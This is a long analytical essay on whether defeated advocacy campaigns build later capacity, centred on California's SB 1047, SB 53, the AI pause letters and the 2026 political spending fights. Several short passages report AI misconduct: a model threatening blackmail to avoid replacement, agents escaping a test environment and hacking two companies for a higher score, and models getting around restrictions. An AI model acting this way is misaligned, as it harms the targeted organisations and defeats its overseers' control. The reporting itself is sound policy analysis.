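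The interviews took place after people had decided to stay or leave, and those who stayed may have lowered their expectations to justify the decision. Eklöf and colleagues also cite warnings from earlier research that activists who keep redefining success may stick with tactics that don't work. The pandemic complicates the comparison too, because it stopped the meetings that had kept some people involved. Three former members still worked on climate through party politics or journalism after leaving the group.

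These studies cover supporters and volunteers, and paid staff may react differently. Whatever she feels about a defeat, a policy expert may stay because her salary continues or leave because a grant has ended. An advocacy group with six employees could lose much of its expertise if two resigned, even if every volunteer came back. Of the findings, those on exhaustion probably apply most directly to staff, who may also face urgent work with nobody to replace them.

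### Near misses and routs

None of these studies compares a narrow defeat with a heavy one. The closest evidence is a longitudinal study that Eklöf and colleagues cite, in which activists who thought they would reach their goal soon were more likely to stay involved. A narrow loss could give people that impression, as the half-point defeat of California's tobacco tax in 2012 probably did. The Australian opponents lost by about 23 points and then saw Parliament change the law, so those who gave up may have judged their chances correctly.

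A heavy defeat may also be more likely to radicalize the people who stay. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* summarizes theories that people become more willing to take radical action when they believe they have no power within the system and therefore nothing to lose. A group that has lost heavily several times has much more reason to believe this than one that lost by half a point.

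But a defeat can look narrower than it was, as Fleischer found with Proposition 8. Campaigners who rely on an apparent near miss to keep volunteers may lose them after a second defeat.

### How radical tactics can reduce political capacity

A defeated group can become more active but less influential. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 100 of whom favor disruptive protest, and 600 of the others leave after a loss. Those 100 now make up a quarter of the group instead of a tenth, even though nobody has changed their mind. If they replace the group's annual march with monthly blockades, the group will look busier than before, but the legislator who sponsored its last bill may no longer want to be associated with it.

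When moderates leave, the remaining radicals can also become more willing to escalate. Hobbs and Onursal (2025) argue in *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization* that a large enough number of moderates makes radical participants less willing to escalate. Data on protests supported their model, though they studied protests in general and not the aftermath of defeats.

Radical tactics can then put off the public. Across three experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that actions such as blocking traffic and damaging property lowered support for a cause because people identified less with the movement. Activists may also come to feel less connected to the public. Becker and Tausch report that German students who took part in more radical protests later identified less with students as a whole. In a follow-up experiment, students who imagined blocking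 a highway or burning a car showed this drop in identification only when told that other students did not support them.

No study here follows one movement from a defeat through radicalization to a loss of influence, so this sequence combines findings from different settings. A group cannot avoid the problem simply by pushing out its radicals. In Australia, the people most ready to justify radical action were generally also the most willing to do conventional work.

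However, experiments in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* found that a radical faction can make a moderate one more popular. A movement might therefore gain political capacity overall even while its radical groups lose support. But this requires a moderate group that officials can work with, and moderates may be among the people who leave after a defeat.

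## The vetoed California AI safety bill and the laws that followed

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill on the same subject. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both.

Most campaigns in the earlier case histories lost because they could not win a majority. SB 1047 had passed both houses of the legislature, so its supporters already had much of the political capacity they needed and only had to persuade the governor.

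### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to protect such a model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan before training began. The plan would have had to include tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

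Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes in the bill's scope, and it planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

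Supporters considered these duties modest. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, note that most developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Wiener also softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill then required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The final text required "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply to people whose products might hurt others.

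### The coalition and its opponents

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, reports that CalCompute was the economic group's idea and that the sponsors combined their wish lists.

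On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They listed as allies more than 70 academic researchers, 120 employees of leading AI companies and 180 artists, along with several unions. They also claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against.

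Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and the AI company Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed it. The state senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1. Astral Codex Ten gives the final votes as 49–15 in the assembly and 29–9 in the senate.

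### The critics' case

Many critics worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and change. The AI Alliance, a technology group, warned that the bill would burden open-source developers and leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. The worry had some basis, because a developer's duties extended to some copies that others had modified. But the duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled.

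In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2024) objected to regulating a general-purpose technology instead of its dangerous uses. He compared the bill's liability rules to penalizing carmakers for accidents. That comparison is weak, since carmakers are liable when their carelessness causes an accident, and Kohler and Klaus point out that AI developers already have a similar duty. Bailey is more persuasive about the harm delay could do. If a safety law slows research on drugs or rare diseases, people may die who would otherwise have lived, and he thought the bill's authors had not counted those deaths. Other critics argued that it was too early for audits because there was not yet agreement on good safety practice.

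Astral Codex Ten used share prices to test the claim that the bill would devastate the AI industry. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI stocks by about a third of the damage investors expected from the bill. The four stocks it checked rose by an average of 0.5 percent, the same as the Nasdaq. This counts against predictions of disaster, but the test cannot detect a small cost or one that falls mainly on private startups.

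### The veto and the sponsors' response

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could create "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He agreed with Wiener, however, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

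The governor's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models does not fit his signing of SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also takes no more account of how people use a model than SB 1047 did. Of his stated reasons for the veto, only the demand for evidence clearly shaped the later law. Astral Codex Ten blames lobbying by the governor's wealthy allies, chiefly the investor Ron Conway, but relies on anonymous sources from the losing side. It also doubts that anyone sincerely wanted smaller models covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups did argue for covering them in 2025 and said they had held the same position on SB 1047, though that position was convenient for them.

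The sponsors predicted that their campaign would outlast the bill. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener said that "the work of this incredible coalition will continue to bear fruit". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety" and that "we're just getting started". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said "we will not be stopped by" the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action was gloomier and said Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to set rules for AI.

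The sponsors made these claims before anyone knew what would follow, but the claims are too vague to check. Astral Codex Ten was more specific, predicting a policy victory within three years. Its author also joked that Newsom's promised search for better rules would never finish. He was too pessimistic about what came next, as the veterans of the smoking and marriage campaigns had been.

### How SB 1047 led to SB 53

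On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write AI rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley.

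Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report dangerous incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it stressed independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, as a reason to make AI companies disclose their own findings. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a September 2025 news article, concludes that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that they did not seriously discuss legal liability. That agreement was valuable to the sponsors because one of the bill's best-known opponents had helped lead the group.

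SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047", the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 and the senate passed an early version 37–0 in May, both before the report was finished, so the May vote is weak evidence of support for the final text. The assembly voted 45–7 for the bill in September (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025), and the senate approved the final version 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

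Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors. A new group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode, so his experience stayed in the coalition.

Fewer of the other allies came back. Of the eleven unions, nonprofits and startups that the sponsors named in their 2024 coalition, only four appear on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of supporters for SB 53: the state labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers and the family group ParentsTogether. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, prominent in 2024, is missing. The list understates support, since a group may like a bill without registering, and some may have felt less needed on a bill that was more likely to become law. New supporters such as Common Sense Media also joined.

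Some companies and trade groups changed position, largely because the bill had changed. Anthropic had called SB 1047 good on balance, but it fully supported SB 53. In its letter of support, it mentioned "lessons learned" from the earlier bill and criticized that bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". The state Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet moved from opposing SB 1047 to opposing SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. OpenAI, according to Transformer, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill partly meets this request by letting the state accept federal rules that are at least as strict.

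### What SB 53 kept, weakened and dropped

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, and had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Required; the company must publish and follow it but chooses the content |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
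| Release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Banned | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | Dropped |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Included incidents that only raised the risk of disaster | Mostly limited to incidents that cause harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including those of contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
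| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| State body | Board of Frontier Models | No board; a state department suggests new definitions |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

For a model that cost $500 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first offense, fifty times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

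The change to incident reports may matter more. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even before anyone used it, if the theft clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning is much less useful. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, which can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

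SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Members of the public can report incidents too.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version had required audits starting in 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and protected contractors who reported dangers. Lawmakers narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models, a local form of the preemption that the tobacco industry had sought in California.

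### How the law has worked so far

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm. State officials do not have to publish their first totals of incident and whistleblower reports until January 2027, and the totals will not identify the companies.

Most large developers now publish safety plans, but this is weak evidence that the law works, because most of them already did. The law adds a duty to follow the plan, which would matter most when a company is under pressure to release a model quickly. Without audits, as Transformer points out, the state will probably learn of a violation only if an employee reports it.

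### New York, Illinois and later California bills

Both houses of New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, by September 2025. It has since become law and takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. The version the legislature passed was stricter than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

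Those details suggest that New York's drafters had read California's SB 1047 closely. The June 2024 version of the bill also had a 72-hour deadline. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million, and 10 and 30 percent of that are $10 million and $30 million. The match could be a coincidence, and a statement from the drafters would be better evidence.

Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. A common subject isn't enough to credit these bills to SB 1047, because SB 53 was already law by then and lawmakers could have copied from it without knowing much about the vetoed bill. A common author, two common sponsors and an official acknowledgment connect SB 53 to SB 1047, and crediting the later bills to SB 1047 should require equally strong evidence.

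### Did the defeat build capacity?

The working group is the best evidence that it did. Newsom had already ordered studies of AI risks to critical infrastructure in 2023, but he created this group in response to SB 1047 and probably would not have convened it when he did without the 2024 campaign. The group's report gave the next bill an authority that its sponsors could not have given it.

The sponsors also learned what the governor would accept. After the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not offered this guidance while the bill could still be amended. This fits Ganz's point about learning through action, though the year's delay was a serious drawback.

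There is less evidence of a gain in organizational capacity. Wiener was already in office, and the returning sponsors existed before the campaign. The final version of each bill received 29 votes in the senate, although the second bill required much less of companies. The defeat seems to have changed the sponsors' standing with the governor more than their strength in the legislature.

### Would a softer first bill have done better?

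Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, suggested after the veto that its supporters split it into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. If they had proposed only disclosure rules in 2024, Newsom might have signed them, and a law could have taken effect a year earlier. That law might also have been stronger than SB 53, if the fight over SB 1047 made audits and liability so controversial that the sponsors could not get them the second time.

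The removal of audits from SB 53 fits that explanation, but companies might have fought audits just as hard if SB 1047 had never existed. Astral Codex Ten doubted that concessions would have helped, since opponents had ignored Wiener's concessions in 2024. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 partly by contrasting it with SB 1047. A disclosure bill in 2024 would have had no stricter predecessor to be compared with.

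Bailey was partly right in predicting that the veto could lead to more pragmatic policy. He wanted more transparency and agreement among companies, researchers and officials, and SB 53 achieved some of both. He also thought the debate was moving away from catastrophic risks, but SB 53 is almost entirely about them. Whether it is a better law than the vetoed bill depends mainly on how likely those catastrophes are. For people who think them remote, SB 53 gets most of the useful information at a much lower cost, while people who expect them soon will care more about the loss of audits and of the power to stop a dangerous release.

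Ball was fairly relaxed about the second bill. He told Transformer that it would not address most Americans' worries about AI, but that it could still be worth doing.

### Would a law have come anyway?

AI models improved considerably between the two bills, which gave lawmakers new reasons to act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a test, not yet available in 2024, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and threatened to reveal his affair to prevent this. Even the state Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the veto, expected work on new standards the following year. Bailey counted more than 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, though most were probably about other subjects.

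Better models gave every state and Congress the same reasons to act, but California was the first state to pass a law on frontier models. SB 1047 is one explanation, though California also has most of the leading AI companies and a record of regulating technology early, so it might have been first anyway. Some disclosure law would probably have passed within a few years even without the 2024 campaign, which probably had more influence on when the law passed and who wrote it. There may be little time left to set AI policy, so passing a law earlier matters more than it did for smoking rules.

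New York's RAISE Act could support either explanation. If its drafters worked mostly from SB 1047, the defeated campaign produced benefits in a second state. If they started independently, legislators could reach a similar law without that campaign.

Leicht's doubt that a comprehensive safety law will pass by 2028 still stands, because SB 53 is too narrow to count as one. Opponents have also put new money into politics since the veto, so the next attempt to restore audits or liability may be harder than the last.

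### Evidence that would help

Records from the governor's office could show whether Newsom would have signed a disclosure bill in 2024. If his staff had said they wanted one, the sponsors' decision to ask for more than disclosure would look like a mistake. If his staff had no position on such a bill until after the veto, the campaign more plausibly created the opening for SB 53.

The early drafts of the New York and Illinois bills would show how much text came from California and from which bill. Knowing which sponsors of frontier AI bills after 2024 had worked with the SB 1047 coalition would also help. If sponsors with no contact with the coalition introduced similar bills just as early and passed them as often, the laws would probably have passed without the SB 1047 campaign.

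The sponsors could settle much of the question about organizational capacity by publishing their staff numbers, budgets and supporter lists for 2023 and 2025. More than 4,000 people called Newsom's office in September 2024 to ask him to sign SB 1047. The number who called again a year later would show how much of that support the sponsors had kept.

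## Other AI safety campaigns that lost, and the opposition that grew

SB 1047 fell one signature short of becoming law, but the best-known AI safety campaign before it came nowhere near its aim. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no major lab did.

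### The 2023 pause letter

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) collected 31,810 signatures. The signers described an "out-of-control race" among the labs and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop on their own. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, signed, and his institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Elon Musk also signed, and started his own AI company within four months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign.

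The letter left little new organization behind. The institute already had more than 25,000 newsletter subscribers when it announced the letter (Akhil 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). PauseAI, a protest group with volunteer chapters in several countries, started that spring and took its name from the same demand. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date, and the model alarmed many people who never read the letter. Geoffrey Hinton, who became as prominent a critic as Bengio, had not signed.

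In May 2023 Altman and Amodei did sign a one-sentence declaration, organized by another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The declaration did not include a call for a pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific agreement that it could be safe.

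The clearest link is to SB 1047, which the institute backed and its director of US policy, Landon Klein, defended in Pluribus News. The bill included outside audits and liability when AI causes harm, both of which the 2023 letter had called for. Neither idea was new in 2023, so the overlap shows continuity in what the institute wanted more than any effect of the letter on California's legislators.

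### "Pacing the Frontier" and the pauses of 2026

A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatories, all of whom worked for firms building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. A day later, the count had passed 1,200, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

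The employees asked for much less than the signers of 2023. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's endorsement put the need for slower progress "at some point in the future".

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment. They reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that the industry might have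 to pace development to give society time to prepare.

More pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during tests. On August 31 it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

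That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

Altman attributes the pause to the breach. Company leaders have little reason to credit critics they ignored, so his account does not rule out some influence from the 2023 letter. But the timing supports his account, since the labs went more than three years without pausing and then paused within weeks of the incidents.

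The incidents explain the employees' letter less completely. A week would have been little time to collect 1,134 names at rival companies, so the organizers may have started before the breach became public. The letter starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which was not the situation in 2023. Amodei had written about the mismatch between fast AI progress and slow government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, before the July disclosure. He noted that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

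The 2023 letter may have made a pause easier to propose by putting the idea into public debate early. Comparing the 2023 and 2026 signers would begin to test this. If many of the 2026 signers had also signed in 2023, or said that the first letter had influenced them, the case for losing forward would be stronger. So far, the evidence favors the incidents and the approach of automated research as explanations. The pauses fell well short of the original demand, because each company stopped only part of its work, and mostly for weeks.

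### Political money on both sides

The AI industry also organized. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network built around super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a copy of the launch announcement, lists Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among the backers. The backers had committed more than $100 million, and the network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

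Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, notes that Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent $10 million against another candidate, Katie Porter. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was a spokesman for Fairshake. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state AI rules.

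The other side organized a few months later. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the group $20 million in early 2026 and Amodei gave $1 million of his own. By late September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

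AI safety advocates had nothing like this during the fight over SB 1047, but little of it visibly came from that campaign. The founders were former politicians, and the largest donor was a company that had given the bill only cautious support. A movement's capacity can grow after a defeat because a rich ally arrives, whether or not the defeat helped bring that ally in.

### Did SB 1047 provoke the industry?

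Leicht warned in 2024 that the veto had left behind an opposition whose members knew one another. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, and that the startup investor Y Combinator also lobbied against the bill. Sunny Gandhi, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. Klein thought the venture capitalists had activated a network of AI companies. A year later, Andreessen Horowitz and Conway, who had both opposed the bill, were funding Leading the Future.

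But Andreessen Horowitz had decided to enter electoral politics by December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. That month, Ben Horowitz promised that the firm would for the first time back candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. In Horowitz (2023), *Politics and the Future*, he objected to "regulating math, FLOPs", meaning rules based on the amount of computing used to train a model. President Biden had included such a rule in an executive order that October.

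Alan Butler writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that technology companies had also complained about a "patchwork" of state laws since California adopted a privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020. Butler runs a privacy group that opposes preemption, so he has no obvious reason to clear AI safety advocates of blame. Leading the Future's leaders also used the word "patchwork" at their launch, when they described a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. Their announcement does not mention SB 1047.

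The industry also had a more recent grievance. In July 2025, eight weeks before the new network launched, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported. If that vote prompted the network, the industry was trying to lose forward too. But the organizers may already have been raising money before the vote.

SB 1047 probably gave the opposition practice and some of its contacts. It is much less likely to be the reason opponents raised $100 million, given Horowitz's earlier promise, Fairshake's success in 2024 and the hundreds of billions of dollars companies were investing in AI each year. Without the bill, the industry would still have had laws in New York, Colorado and elsewhere to fight. Private messages among the founders could settle the question, as the tobacco companies' papers did for California's smoking measures, but nobody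 has published any.

### The races of 2026

Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first major target. Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer, had written the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. His legislation had angered the group, according to an AP report in Newsday (2026). Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Fortune (2026) reported that, by late June, this was the only race in the country where the two sides had fought each other directly.

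Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led 39 percent to 35, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores said afterward that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example", as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. The advertisements could have accounted for a four-point margin in a crowded field, but Lasher also had the retiring congressman's support. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating the result as a simple victory for AI money. Lasher had also co-sponsored AI safety legislation.

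After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to how Leading the Future had fought the race that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October Conway said through a spokesman that he would not give again. This is better evidence for losing forward than most of what followed the 2023 letter, because the reaction came quickly and cost the opponents an identifiable sum. But it depended on outrage at the winners' tactics, which no campaign can count on.

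Wiener, by contrast, won the San Francisco House seat in November that Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, was giving up. Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. His election puts the sponsor of a defeated bill in a position to write federal law, a gain in political capacity for AI safety advocates. But SB 1047's defeat explains at most a small part of his win. He had been a state senator since 2016, was well known for his work on housing, and had passed SB 53 before the election.

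| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The win rates in Bloomberg's count, 85 percent against 59, are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. The winners it backed did not always support its goals. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

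*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks put most of their effort into primaries and largely stayed out of the general election. Voters had meanwhile turned against the industry for reasons that had little to do with either network, including unpopular data centers and a series of AI-enabled hacks. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. A 2026 candidate who wanted to regulate AI could draw on this opposition without help from the campaigns of 2023 and 2024.

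### Preemption from 2025 to December 2026

AI companies facing state laws turned to Congress, much as California's cigarette makers turned to the state capitol when they began losing in city councils. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Senator Ted Cruz's ten-year ban went further than many of them had wanted, because it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban from the budget bill.

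Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to another unrelated bill that December and failed again. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Its plan said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The plan would have threatened the main provisions of SB 53.

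Each new proposal in Congress offered opponents more than the last. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 and included the audits that California's lawmakers had dropped.

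Opposition can make later safety laws harder to pass, but here the industry's desire for a single national rule also gave advocates something to bargain with. Their leverage came from state laws already in force or on the way, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a defeated bill alone would have left the companies with nothing to preempt.

Pressure on the states also had some effect without a new federal law. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker one based on consumer notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Butler's group replied that the commission lacked that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State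 AI* (2026).

The November elections strengthened the states' position. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill she had introduced with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without him. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Her party is still four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

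By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. At a panel in Washington on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticized the three-year freeze in the FRONTIER Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia had withdrawn his own bill on safety plans and whistleblowers earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

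## When the claim holds for AI safety advocacy

Losing forward depends on getting a second chance, and Fiefia's bill will get one within months. A lost campaign must also leave behind an organization that survives and understands why it lost, and it must not help opponents more than its own side. AI safety groups have met these conditions fairly well. Having enough time is the harder condition to meet, because some forecasters expect AI to take over its own development in 2027, while others expect human-level AI around 2050.

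### Survival and lessons

Public First failed to get Alex Bores elected, but other candidates it backed won in November. NDTV Profit lists Manny Rutinel, who won a seat in Congress, among them. Rutinel was an architect of the Colorado AI law that the state replaced with a much weaker one in May. According to Miller and colleagues, he had made his support for such laws central to his campaign.

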